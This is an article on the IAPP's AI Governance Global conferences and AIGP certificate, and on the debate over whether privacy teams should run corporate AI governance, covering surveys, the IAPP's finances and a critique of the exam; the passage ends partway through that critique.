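# IAPP AI Governance Global and the AI governance profession: its role and its critics

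## What AI Governance Global is and how it grew out of a privacy association

AI Governance Global (AIGG) is a series of conferences for people who manage how companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence. The IAPP, the main professional association for privacy workers, held the first one in Boston in November 2023 and has since held others in North America and Europe. The speakers are mostly company lawyers, privacy officers, outside counsel and regulators. The conferences cover corporate AI governance, meaning the policies, reviews, records and roles through which an organization manages the AI it builds, buys or uses. The IAPP also sells a certificate, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), which it announced on the same day as the first conference.

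The series is easiest to understand as the IAPP's attempt to help turn a new area of law into an occupation, as it had done once before.

### The association

The IAPP began in 2000 as a group for corporate privacy officers. It had about 100 members, and most major corporations had no such officer, according to McGrail in *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*. Agnes Bundy Scanlan, the first chair of its board, recalled that when the head of human resources at Fleet Bank suggested she apply for the post of privacy officer, she asked, "What's that?" In 2002 the group merged with a rival. The combined association had 300 members when it hired J. Trevor Hughes as executive director that December, according to Bryant in *Celebrating 20 years*. Hughes has led it ever since. In 2003 it became the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a name that made room for staff below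 the rank of chief privacy officer.

The association grew along with data protection law. It had over 6,500 members in 50 countries at its tenth anniversary, according to Hunton's *IAPP Explores the Future of the Privacy Profession*, and 50,000 in 2019. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had taken effect in 2018. It requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer and document what they do with personal data, which created work that people had to learn to do. Membership had reached 80,000 by May 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023). The IAPP now counts more than 100,000 professionals and has members in 155 countries.

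The IAPP describes itself as "policy neutral". According to Grant Thornton's short profile, *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, the association does not advocate or lobby for any position on privacy issues. The IAPP also applies this neutrality to its conferences, where it sees a responsibility to "showcase a broad spectrum of voices and perspectives".

The IAPP takes no side on what an AI law should contain, but its mission is to promote a profession, and from the start it took a side on who should do AI governance. On 10 May 2023 the IAPP (2023) announced an AI Governance Center, the first conference, and the new training and certificate. Hughes said in the announcement that privacy professionals had transferable experience and were "well suited" to the work. The IAPP ended a letter to members by asking them to "alert your teams that they need to broaden their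 skills". In the first conference's listing on The Boston Calendar, the organizers called the association "ideally positioned" for the subject because of its 23 years in privacy.

Hughes also made a practical argument, telling Bloomberg Law that there were plenty of AI frameworks and principles but fewer "tools and structures inside organizations" to put them into effect. Privacy officers had spent two decades supplying roughly those things for data protection. The center's advisory board also drew on the privacy profession. Five of its 17 members ran privacy at large companies, including Microsoft, Google and IBM, while others were academics, such as Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University. In October the IAPP (2023) appointed the center's first managing director, Ashley Casovan, who came from the Responsible AI Institute rather than a privacy office.

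Training for the AIGP started in 2023. The first exam was on 5 April 2024 at the IAPP's Global Privacy Summit in Washington, according to Jacob's *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification* (2024).

The IAPP changed its formal identity last. In September 2024 it rewrote its mission, which is now to "define, promote and improve the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility" (IAPP, 2024). It also dropped its full name, so the four letters no longer officially stand for anything. It said it did so because organizations face overlapping and conflicting digital rules and are trying to align their oversight of privacy, AI and cybersecurity law. "Digital responsibility" is its loose term for these and related fields.

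### What the job consists of

Suppose a company's human resources department wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. The person responsible for AI governance enters the tool in an inventory of the company's AI uses, with its purpose, its supplier and the data it takes in. The next step is an impact assessment, which covers whom the rankings could harm, how badly, and what would reduce the harm. An obvious worry is that the software marks down applicants of one sex or ethnic group.

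The governance worker, usually with colleagues from procurement and legal, also asks what testing the supplier has done, whether the supplier may train its own models on the applicants' data, and who pays if something goes wrong. Company policy determines who can approve the purchase and on what conditions, such as having a recruiter look at every rejection. Once the tool is running, somebody has to monitor its results and reopen the assessment when the supplier changes the model. The stakes are partly legal in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 classes hiring software as "high-risk". The term refers to AI in listed sensitive uses, not to catastrophic risk.

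Much of this has a direct model in privacy work:

| AI governance task | Counterpart in privacy work |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | The record of data processing that the GDPR requires |
| Impact assessment | The data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky processing |
| Vendor review | Checks on, and contracts with, outside firms that handle personal data |
| Policy on AI use | Privacy policies and rules on the classification of data |
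| Monitoring after launch | Partial: periodic privacy reviews and the reporting of data breaches |
| Fairness and performance testing | No close counterpart |

Companies were already borrowing in this way in 2023. In *Takeaways from the IAPP AI Governance Global Conference*, Castic and Ruehr, two privacy lawyers who attended the first conference, described firms that had revised their vendor-risk procedures to cover AI. Other firms used their data classification policies to decide what staff could type into an outside AI tool. Bloomberg Law also identified impact assessments as an area of overlap. A privacy assessment examines how a new product would affect the data an organization holds, and a similar assessment could examine how an AI system would affect its users, such as people who apply for a loan.

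The analogy is weaker in the bottom rows of the table. An applicant-ranking tool can handle every piece of personal data lawfully and still rank people badly. Tracing where the data went won't reveal this; someone has to test the outputs and know how to interpret the results. Monitoring has also become more technical. *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (Casovan, 2026) describes a panel at the IAPP's 2026 Global Summit on the events that should trigger a fresh review. These included new legislation and changes in data sources, which a privacy officer would know how to handle, as well as shifts in a system's core functionality and its model's performance, which are harder for a legal department to spot.

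This is one reason the work rarely belongs to a single team. Castic and Ruehr describe a typical program as having a committee from several departments that sets the company's tolerance for risk and reviews proposed uses. Privacy teams played an important part but were "not necessarily owning AI governance". At many companies the business side owned or co-owned it, especially where AI was central to the product.

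### Boston, November 2023

The first AIGG ran from 31 October to 3 November 2023 at a hotel on the Boston waterfront, with training days before the main conference. *In Case You Missed It* (Marathe, 2023) reported that it was full at 1,200 attendees, many of them lawyers, technologists and policy advisers to governments. The timing was lucky because, in the same few days, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers, and governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit reached the Bletchley agreement, as *Credo AI’s Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference* (Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck, 2023) noted.

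A good part of the agenda came from privacy law. Marathe lists panels on how the GDPR would, or could, accommodate AI, on the executive order, and on "algorithmic disgorgement", a remedy in which the US Federal Trade Commission makes a company delete improperly gathered data and the models built from it. Castic and Ruehr also came away with a warning about disgorgement. They reported much discussion of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, and found no consensus among regulators on how to assess AI risks.

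Their account is mostly reassuring. They wrote that building a program is "manageable" and that a privacy professional already has many of the key skills. They advised companies not to ban or ignore AI, because a missed business opportunity may be the bigger risk, and to fit their safeguards to their own appetite for risk. But many companies struggled to pay for AI governance, especially those that saw it purely as compliance. Some had found funding by presenting it to business managers as a way to make use of AI.

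Marathe is the only journalist among the writers of these accounts. Castic and Ruehr are partners in a law firm that advises companies on data protection. Transcend's *The future of AI governance* (2023), which names former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern among the speakers and stresses the lessons of privacy, was written by the president of a company that sells AI governance software. Gamboa and colleagues wrote for Credo AI, another such company and a "foundational supporter" of the IAPP's new center. These accounts are good evidence of what the organizers and speakers put forward, but weaker evidence of what a skeptical attendee would have thought of it.

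The program was wider than these summaries suggest. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, reports in *IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* that advocates had an hour-long session on the second afternoon titled "Civil Society and Academia: What We're Missing". Another panel covered the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A research group on AI regulation announced that panel in *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 2/2*. Alignment is a central concern of AI safety research, but attendees did not include it in their lists of takeaways from this first event.

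### Later editions and the 2026 merger

The IAPP has held six editions so far and has announced two more.

| Edition | Main conference | Combined with | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2–3 November 2023 | – | 1,200, according to Marathe |
| Brussels | June 2024 | – | Over 600, according to the IAPP |
| Dublin | 2025 | – | – |
| Boston | 18–19 September 2025 | – | – |
| Dublin | 3–4 June 2026 | – | "Hundreds", according to the IAPP |
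| Seattle | 8–9 October 2026 | Privacy. Security. Risk. | – |
| London | 2027 | UK Intensive | – |
| Vancouver | 16–17 September 2027 | Privacy. Security. Risk. | – |

The IAPP seems not to have held a North American edition in 2024. Its recap of that year covers only Brussels before turning to 2025, and it later wrote that the series "returned to Boston in 2025". The attendance figures are too incomplete to show a trend.

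The Brussels conference had the most prominent corporate speakers. Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Google's regional president Matt Brittin gave keynotes, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, appeared in conversation with the head of CDT. Other speakers included Dragoş Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Much of the discussion was about whether the AI Act could become the standard for AI governance, as the GDPR had for privacy. The IAPP had its own interest in this question because the GDPR had increased its membership.

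The 2025 Boston event leaned more toward writers and scholars, including the robot ethicist Kate Darling, the historian Chris Miller and the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil. Officials spoke again in Dublin in 2026, including Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU's AI Office, and Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Dublin event carried an official G7 label, which the IAPP says acknowledged the conference as contributing to the priorities of France's G7 presidency. The label does not mean that the G7 ran the event or adopted anything said there.

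The session speakers vary less than the keynote speakers. The IAPP's list for Dublin consists mostly of in-house counsel, privacy managers and law firm partners, along with officials from the French, Irish and British data protection authorities. AI developers sent privacy and legal staff too. OpenAI's speaker in Dublin led its work on data, privacy and consumer protection, and Google DeepMind's speaker in Seattle was an associate legal counsel.

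The first joint event was in Seattle, where the IAPP combined the North American AIGG with Privacy. Security. Risk. (P.S.R.), its older autumn conference on privacy and technology. The keynote speakers included the entrepreneur and politician Andrew Yang, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and Washington State's attorney general, Nick Brown. IAPP's *The 2026 call for speaking proposals is open* announces the merger, the new name and the city but gives no reason for the change, and neither does the IAPP's FAQ for the event. The closest thing to a reason is the promotional text in GeekWire's *IAPP Privacy. Security. Risk. + AI Governance Global 2026*, which describes an event where "the branches of digital responsibility converge" and experts from the different professions show "where they connect". That fits the 2024 mission but doesn't show whether the separate conference had been doing well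 or badly.

The IAPP will also hold the 2027 European edition jointly with another conference, its UK Intensive on data protection, in London. It will hold that year's joint North American event in Vancouver.

Meanwhile, AI has moved into the association's main privacy conference, the Global Summit. MLex reported that the 2026 summit was the first where "privacy" was not the only descriptor in the title. To Casovan, the AI sessions there "no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy conference". Some privacy professionals are happy to leave AI governance to others, a member of the IAPP's board observed in *IAPP GPS 2026 reflections*, but the trend is toward taking it on, partly because the status and budgets of privacy teams seem to be declining.

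## Whether AI governance should be built on privacy work

Privacy professionals disagree about whether they should take on AI governance, and much of the debate takes place in the IAPP's own publications. The critics object to privacy teams owning AI governance, not to AIGG or the AIGP.

### The case for building on privacy

Most large organizations already have a privacy office. Its staff assess new products for risk, question vendors, record what the company decided and why, and have some authority to delay a product team. A company that didn't use this office for AI governance would have to build the same processes and authority again.

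The new laws also have requirements similar to those of privacy law. The EU AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and lets them build on a data protection impact assessment they have already done. CMS, an international law firm, points out that transparency, fairness and accountability are already GDPR principles, and that privacy staff are used to working with legal, IT and business teams. In a diagram of the two fields, the IAPP's *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024) places impact assessments, risk management, incident response and individual rights in the overlap, and knowledge of machine-learning systems on the AI side only.

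In an opinion piece for the IAPP, Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, argued from experience that most of the work in AI reviews is about who decides, who is accountable, what the data is for and whether people could get hurt. Tanriverdi has never used the programming language Python and had to look up many of the terms when AI reviews first arrived. But privacy officers already assess HR software that they could not build. Someone does have to validate the fairness metrics and watch for model drift (a model getting less accurate as conditions change), but Tanriverdi tells colleagues that they might not be the ones to do it.

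*When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, by Teresa Troester-Falk, offers companies a way to decide who should do AI governance work. Troester-Falk, founder of the privacy company BlueSky PrivacyStack, sorts the work into what privacy teams should keep, what they should learn, what they should redirect to other teams and what the company should buy. One of her examples is a request to delete personal data that a company has already used to train a model. She uses it to illustrate what privacy teams should learn, but the task involves work in all four categories.

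In AI governance, the privacy team still does its familiar work of finding out where the data is, which vendors process it and whether the law requires deletion. It also has to learn to ask whether the data was used to train a model. If it was, deleting the original record leaves the model unchanged. Removing the data's influence may require retraining the model without it or using "unlearning" techniques, which try to achieve the same result with less computation but which many vendors have not implemented at scale. A vendor may therefore have signed a contract with ordinary deletion language that it can't meaningfully honor.

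The machine-learning engineers do the retraining and record which data went into which model, since nobody can answer the request without that record. The company may have to buy a tool to keep these records, or pay an outside auditor to check a vendor's assurance that the data is gone. The privacy team helps set the requirements for the purchase and judges whether the vendor's answers are credible.

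This is a good but limited defense of privacy's role. A privacy team that did only the familiar part would find the record, delete it and close the request, even though the model would still be trained on the data. The scheme also works only if there is someone else to take the redirected work. Troester-Falk concedes that machine-learning teams are often small and overloaded, and that a company may have nobody working on AI security. The privacy team then tends to absorb the work, which she thinks can weaken the team over time.

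### The case for a separate function

In *The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative*, May Sethaphanich and Anthony SchianodiCola accept that many companies begin by adding AI to the duties of their privacy, security and compliance teams. They think this stops working as a company uses more AI, particularly agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They argue that teams that each manage one kind of risk can't manage AI at scale, so beyond a certain level of adoption a company needs a central function with dedicated staff. Sethaphanich is a senior counsel for AI governance at McDonald's. SchianodiCola advises at Credo AI, which sells software for the kind of function they recommend.

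Privacy, security and legal staff could each approve their own part of the applicant-ranking tool, for instance, while nobody tested the rankings. Much of the AI Act also works like product-safety law. The maker of a high-risk system has to test it and declare that it meets the requirements before selling it, which is closer to a quality engineer's job than a privacy officer's.

A less obvious problem is that building on privacy work can also leave some AI systems unreviewed. Companies that build on their privacy programs commonly add AI questions to the existing privacy assessment, according to the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). But a privacy assessment normally starts when a project uses personal data. A model that predicts when factory equipment will fail may use none, so it may never reach a reviewer, even though a wrong prediction could injure someone. Once someone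 notices this gap, the company can easily close it by starting a review whenever a project uses AI.

The main reply to Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola is that a separate function may be a later stage of the same program. Mastercard's privacy and data strategy teams worked together on GDPR compliance, saw early that the company would need rules for AI, and in 2022 merged their efforts into a central AI governance program. Its staff now include data scientists as well as lawyers and compliance officers. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair the council that reviews potentially high-risk uses. The number of staff also matters. In the survey behind the IAPP's report, 78% of respondents expected their organization to need between one and ten people on AI governance over the following year, and teams at the low end of that range are too small to make much of a separate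 department.

CMS raises a different objection, that the two roles can conflict. A privacy officer wants the company to collect as little personal data as possible, while someone responsible for an AI system may want a large dataset to make the system more trustworthy. For example, testing a hiring tool for ethnic bias is much easier with data on applicants' ethnicity, which is among the data the GDPR protects most strictly. CMS recommends defining the two roles clearly, including who reports to whom.

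Clear definitions help if two people hold the roles. If one person holds both, the definitions make the conflict between them clearer but don't remove it. A company faces this trade-off however it divides the jobs, and an ordinary privacy manager who understands both sides may be well placed to make it. The objection is much stronger for a data protection officer, who under the GDPR has to monitor the company independently and can take on other duties only if they create no conflict of interests. An officer who approved the ethnicity dataset can't credibly review that decision afterwards.

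CMS also warns that extra duties could burn privacy staff out and make them worse at both jobs. A fair amount of evidence suggests that they are busy. According to the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), the average organization handles nearly 5,000 privacy requests, reviews and assessments a year. The IAPP estimates that these would occupy one or two full-time employees if each task took half an hour, and seven if each took two and a half hours. TRU Staffing Partners' *Evolving Jobs in Privacy* (2024), a recruiter's survey of more than 100 chief privacy officers at large US companies, found that AI governance took up 15–25% of their time. The median privacy team shrank from eight people to five in a year, according to a 2026 survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff.

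One reply is that AI brings privacy teams money. ITPro's *AI is “forcing a fundamental shift” in data privacy and governance* covers a 2026 study by the technology company Cisco in which nearly all companies were expanding their privacy programs, 90% of them mainly because of AI. But a program can take on more work without getting more people, which would fit ISACA's figures. CMS recommends training, which answers its separate worry that privacy staff lack technical knowledge but takes up more of their time.

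### What the surveys show

Most of the figures on who does AI governance come from the IAPP. In April and May 2024 it surveyed its members with 78 questions, 25 of them about AI governance, and more than 670 people in 45 countries responded. The 2025 profession report combines their answers with case studies of seven companies. It found that 77% of respondents' organizations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those not yet using AI. It also found "no clear best practice" for where in an organization to put the people responsible for AI governance.

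| Team with primary responsibility | Share of organizations | Confident of complying with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 67% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | – |
| IT | 17% | 36% |
| Data governance | 10% | – |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 74% |
| Security | 5% | – |
| All respondents | – | 52% |

The IAPP took the last column as a sign that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams are better candidates to lead. This inference is weak because the respondents were IAPP members, many of them presumably judging their own team, and they answered before the AI Act entered into force. Company size may also explain some of the difference. Organizations where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565 for the whole sample, and the IAPP found that larger organizations were generally more confident.

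AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* has since cited the 67% as the share of companies where the privacy function has primary responsibility for AI governance. This is probably a misreading. The IAPP's one-page summary of the report puts 67% beside almost the same words, but in a list of groups that were more confident than average about the AI Act. The privacy function led AI governance in 22% of organizations.

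Another popular figure, which Troester-Falk cites from the IAPP's salary survey, is that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance. This figure has problems too. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) describes a survey of the IAPP's "global community" in March and April 2025, with more than 1,600 responses from over 60 countries. At least 77% of the respondents held an IAPP certificate. *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), a summary by the software vendor Captain Compliance, repeats the 68% but adds that 36% of all respondents had AI duties, 98% of whom also worked in privacy. DataGrail, another vendor, puts the overall share at about 35%.

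These figures are hard to reconcile. If 68% of privacy professionals but only 36% of all respondents had AI duties, privacy professionals made up at most about half of the sample, which seems too low for a survey of the IAPP's community. The 68% may instead describe a smaller group, such as people who had taken on some extra duty. The *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, which uses the same survey as the profession report, has clearer figures: 69% of chief privacy officers had gained responsibility for AI governance, and 55% of privacy professionals worked in teams responsible for it.

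The IAPP's earlier *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), sponsored by the accounting firm EY, similarly found that 63% of organizations had given their privacy team some responsibility for AI governance. In the IAPP's samples, most privacy teams do some of this work and about a fifth lead it.

It is uncertain how far this holds outside the IAPP's membership. A company with an IAPP member on staff is more likely than most to have a privacy team, and members interested in AI governance are probably more likely to answer questions about it. Both would raise the 77% figure. Engineers and auditors who govern AI but don't belong to a privacy association are largely missing from the responses. Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that talking to privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", but she thought companies were clearly pulling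 privacy teams into AI governance.

Credo AI's involvement is another reason to treat the 2025 report with caution. Its policy director co-wrote the report, and its chief executive contributed a quote about how inconsistent companies' AI assessments are, a problem the company sells software to fix. The report's praise of AI governance as a "strategic differentiator" should therefore probably carry little weight. The 22% figure is more believable, since neither the IAPP nor Credo AI had an obvious reason to want it that low.

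In a newer IAPP survey, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) again drew on the membership and received over 600 responses between April and June 2025. *Digital governance in 2026* (LaLonde, 2026) publicly invited volunteers for the 2026 survey, which received nearly 600 responses. The IAPP's *Navigate* (2026) uses the 2026 survey to rank risks, but the ranking doesn't cover which team leads on AI. Respondents most often chose the political move to give governance and compliance a lower priority (24%), and 20% chose a lack of budget and resources.

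### How much of this the IAPP caused

Several companies gave AI governance to privacy staff before the IAPP had an AI conference or certificate to sell. Besides Mastercard, the profession report describes Randstad, a recruitment company whose legal and data protection department spotted the legal problems with machine learning in 2018 and helped write AI principles in 2019. IBM gave the job to its Chief Privacy Office, which adapted a system it had built for GDPR compliance and later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The other case studies are more mixed. At Cohere, which develops AI models, a "Responsible Machine Learning" team of technical and nontechnical staff leads the work.

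Troester-Falk traces the methods back further, again mostly to other organizations. The privacy company Nymity published an accountability framework in 2012, and in 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission applied disparate impact (unequal effects on protected groups) to algorithms.

The demand for AI governance work has other causes. The AI Act requires risk management and documentation for high-risk systems. The NIST framework gives companies a voluntary way to organize the same tasks, and CMS recommends ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI against which outside auditors can certify a company. Somebody has to do this work, but none of these documents reserves it for privacy professionals. The GDPR seems to better explain why they so often got it. By the time companies needed people to assess AI, many already had an office that did assessments because of the regulation.

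Other professions also want AI governance work. ISACA has more than 190,000 members, nearly twice as many as the IAPP, and offers its own AI certificates. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covers how people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity and privacy see AI use and policy. However, recruiters seem to see a close link between AI governance and privacy. Barclay Simpson's *2026 Data Privacy and AI Governance Salary and bonus trends* (2026) treats the two as one job market. This gives some independent support to the IAPP's view of the field, although recruiters might treat the two the same way if the IAPP had only followed the market.

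Employers asking for the AIGP would be a clearer sign of influence, but there is little evidence of this. The profession report quotes Heather Domin, who heads responsible AI at the IT company HCLTech and holds the AIGP, as calling it a certificate that "stands out when recruiting new staff". According to the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025), AIGP holders earn 26% more than people with no certificate. But they may also be more senior or more often American, and base pay in the survey was about $190,000 in North America compared with $112,000 in Europe. Kanthasamy and Jones themselves caution that the pay figures for certificates don't necessarily show cause and effect. A better test would be to compare how many job advertisements ask for the AIGP with how many ask for ISACA's certificates.

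In the 2024 survey, respondents expected to need an average of 9.8 people on AI governance within a year, yet only 8% of organizations were recruiting AI governance professionals. Most of these people would have to come from existing staff. The IAPP already had many members who could retrain, which suggests that they would be the certificate's first customers.

The IAPP's influence is easier to see in how people describe the field. CMS opens its discussion of the "current market trend" with IAPP survey figures. AdExchanger bases its account of who owns AI governance on them, and Troester-Falk uses the 68% figure to support her argument that privacy teams have been doing much of this work for years. A manager who looks up where other companies put AI governance will mostly find answers from privacy professionals.

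## The business of conferences and credentials, and what they certify

The IAPP is a nonprofit, but it earns about nine-tenths of its income by selling things, mostly to privacy professionals and their employers. ProPublica's compilation of its US tax filings, *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, lists revenue of $71.3 million in 2024, including $63.7 million from "program services", the tax form's term for an organization's main activities. In 2023, revenue was $62.9 million, including $59.3 million from program services. The IAPP reported no donations in either year. It ended 2024 with a surplus of $11.2 million and net assets of $94.7 million, enough to cover about a year and a half of spending.

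These totals don't isolate income from AI. The full filing for 2022, in ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, does split program revenue by activity:

| Source of program revenue, 2022 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training and certification | $18.9 million | 35% |
| Events | $18.7 million | 35% |
| Membership dues | $12.9 million | 24% |
| Advertising and publications | $3.1 million | 6% |

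This was the year before the IAPP announced AIGG and the AIGP, so the table shows the business that it extended to AI. The table doesn't list sponsorship separately, but it presumably falls mostly under events. The IAPP spent $7.1 million on conferences and meetings that year and $2.7 million on certification, excluding staff costs, which made up 60% of all spending. Intellispect's *International Association of Privacy Professionals*, which extracts data from the 2023 filing, puts conference costs at $10.0 million in the year of the first AIGG, although other events may explain much of the increase.

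AI doesn't yet seem to have helped the IAPP's finances as much as the GDPR did. Program revenue rose by 49% in 2018, when the GDPR took effect. It rose by only 8% in 2024, the first year of the AIGP exam, down from 11% the year before. But AI income could have grown quickly while privacy income stagnated, and most of the AI Act's requirements did not yet apply in 2024.

### What it costs to attend and stay certified

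The IAPP price list for Dublin in 2026 shows how the products fit together. At the regular rate, someone who attended the conference, took the AIGP training and sat the exam there would pay:

| | Member | Nonmember |
|---|---|---|
| Main conference | €1,415 | €1,565 |
| AIGP training and exam | €1,495 | €1,695 |
| Total | €2,910 | €3,260 |

The exam cost €400 on its own but added only €100 to the price of the training. Membership costs $295 a year and saved €350 on this package, so a nonmember buying all of it would have saved money by joining first. Many buyers were probably spending their employer's money, and the IAPP offers a template letter for asking a manager to approve the trip.

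To hold the certificate, a candidate must pass the exam and either buy a membership or pay a $250 maintenance fee that covers two years, according to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*. By the end of each two-year term, the holder must have earned 20 hours of continuing education for each certificate and kept up the fee or the membership. If a membership that covers the fee lapses, the IAPP suspends the certificate immediately (IAPP, 2025).

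Conference attendance counts toward renewal. The main conference in Dublin was worth 12 credits, according to the IAPP, so an AIGP holder who went to one such conference a year would exceed the requirement by four credits. The IAPP adds the credits automatically, without a cap, and applies them to every certificate a person holds. Holders can also renew without attending AIGG. An hour at another organization's event earns the same credit, also without a cap, though the holder has to report it and may face an audit. Holders can earn up to five credits per term by reading, or they can retake the exam instead of collecting credits.

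The rules therefore make the conference convenient but not compulsory. The fee of $250 every two years is harder to avoid. More than 41,000 people hold at least one IAPP certificate. If each paid only that fee, the IAPP would receive about $5 million a year, and those who choose membership pay more.

There is a reasonable case for charging fees. Conferences and exams cost money to run, and without the fees the IAPP would have to raise more from sponsors, who have products to sell. It charges academics €595 and public-sector and nonprofit staff €995 for the Dublin conference. It also publishes the exam syllabus for free and tells candidates they can pass without buying any of its study materials. Renewal has a purpose too, since someone who last studied AI law in early 2024 would have missed the final text of the AI Act. The prices are harder to justify, because with a surplus and reserves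 of this size, the IAPP could probably charge individuals less, especially people who pay for themselves.

### What sponsors gain

Sponsors and exhibitors pay to meet the people who choose software and advisers. The IAPP's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, a general pitch for its conferences, promises "valuable leads" and says that 82% of attendees can recommend or decide on purchases. According to the IAPP's *For exhibitors*, an exhibitor at the 2024 Brussels AIGG received two exhibit hall passes and could send delegates one mailing before the event and one after. The mailings went through an outside mail house, and the IAPP says it never sells the delegate list.

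The software company Transcend was the title sponsor in Brussels. It advertised a booth with product demonstrations, a lounge and a breakout session with its chief executive, Ben Brook (Transcend, 2024). Nearly 150 people came to the session, and Brook also introduced the conversation between Nick Clegg and the head of CDT, according to Transcend's *4 Lessons You Need To Know from IAPP AI Governance Global 2024* (2024).

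One of the four lessons was that privacy professionals are "best suited to tackle AI governance challenges". Transcend conceded that copyright, biased outputs and social manipulation fall outside ordinary privacy work, but thought privacy professionals could easily extend their experience to cover them. Another lesson was that older privacy tools can't keep up with AI, and Transcend ended the article by recommending the kind of software it makes.

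Transcend may be right about privacy professionals, but it would have a commercial reason to say so even if it were wrong. Privacy teams already buy its products, and a team that takes over AI governance has a reason to buy more. This does not show that Transcend influenced other speakers or the IAPP's choice of topics. It did get a place on the program and a plausible claim to report what "the collective industry" had concluded there. The IAPP's policy neutrality does not prevent this, because it concerns what the law should be, not who should do the work or which tools they should use.

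### What the AIGP tests

The AIGP exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, some of them about short scenarios, and lasts two and three-quarter hours. The IAPP advises at least 30 hours of study for its exams. It bases the questions on a public syllabus, the Body of Knowledge, which it drew up with the AI Governance Center's advisory board, according to IAPP's *AIGP candidate handbook* (2024).

The version that took effect in February 2025 has four parts:

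- **Foundations:** what AI is, why it needs governance, and what roles and policies an organization should have.
- **Laws, standards and frameworks:** how privacy law and other existing laws apply to AI, along with the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO standards.
- **Development:** how to govern the design of a system, its training data, its testing and its release.
- **Deployment and use:** how to choose a system, assess it and monitor it afterwards.

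Someone who has learned this material should know which laws apply when human resources asks for the applicant-ranking tool, what an impact assessment should cover, and what to ask the supplier. A multiple-choice exam can't show whether that person could run a bias test or persuade a sales director to wait for the results.

That is still useful to an employer. AI governance is a new job with few experienced applicants, and a manager who has never done it has little basis for judging a candidate. The certificate shows that the candidate has studied the main laws and can use the same terms as lawyers and engineers. The IAPP also separates the staff who write its training from those who write its exams, so that instructors can't teach to questions they have seen. It attributes this rule to its accreditation under an international standard for certifying people. IAPP's *Certification*, an undated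 page, lists four privacy certificates as accredited under that standard, but the AIGP isn't among them.

### Gallaher's objection to the exam

Donna Gallaher, a cybersecurity consultant who advises boards on risk, takes a much harsher view of the certificate in *A Practitioner's Perspective*, a paper for the FAIR Institute. Gallaher already held two IAPP privacy certificates and had found their material "challenging but straightforward". Gallaher failed the AIGP exam twice, despite scoring over 85% on practice tests, and decided not to try again until the IAPP changes its approach to risk.

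The main complaint is that candidates must choose the "best" answer without being told what it should be best for. A question about a vendor with poor data protection might have one answer that is best for legal compliance, another that costs least and a third that keeps the business running. Gallaher came to believe that the mistake was picking "practical" answers when the examiners wanted "utopian" ones.

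In the example, a practice question, a project team finds during testing that its model is biased against a demographic group, but within limits the project set in advance. One answer is to roll the project out to other areas while spending more to find the cause. The other is to form a stakeholder committee to reassess the model and the limits before going further. Gallaher thinks companies would choose the first 99% of the time, but that the second is apparently the correct answer on the exam. The paper argues that people trained to give answers like the second will delay useful projects until business units start to bypass governance altogether.

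Gallaher has a point about the limits. If a company agrees on a threshold and then reopens the question whenever a result comes near it, the threshold is useless, and product teams will learn to ignore it. Companies usually go ahead with the rollout, but that doesn't show they should. The team doesn't know what is causing the bias, so it can't know whether the bias will stay within the limits when the model is used on different people in other areas. A sensible company might keep the model where it is, investigate, and expand later. Neither answer offers this option, which supports the complaint that the question is poor, but not the claim that rolling out is right. Gallaher isn't consistently against committees either. The paper ends with a mock exam question about how the IAPP should respond to such criticism, and the correct answer is to form "a diverse stakeholder committee".

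Gallaher's remedy is to measure risk in money. The paper objects to rating risks as high, medium or low, an approach it attributes to the exam's reliance on ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. It recommends Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which defines risk as

expected loss per year = loss events per year × average cost of each event.

When risk is estimated in dollars, the best safeguard is the one that reduces expected loss the most per dollar spent. This approach is useful when the company itself bears the loss, as when a system failure halts sales. A forecast of $200,000 a year is also easier to dispute than a "medium" risk rating, which two people in the same meeting can interpret differently.

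The difficulty appears in Gallaher's own example of an AI hiring tool that disadvantages some demographic groups. A conventional assessment might rate this as a high risk and stop the project. Gallaher writes that a FAIR analysis could reach a much lower figure if applicants are unlikely to discover the bias and couldn't sue individually even if they did.

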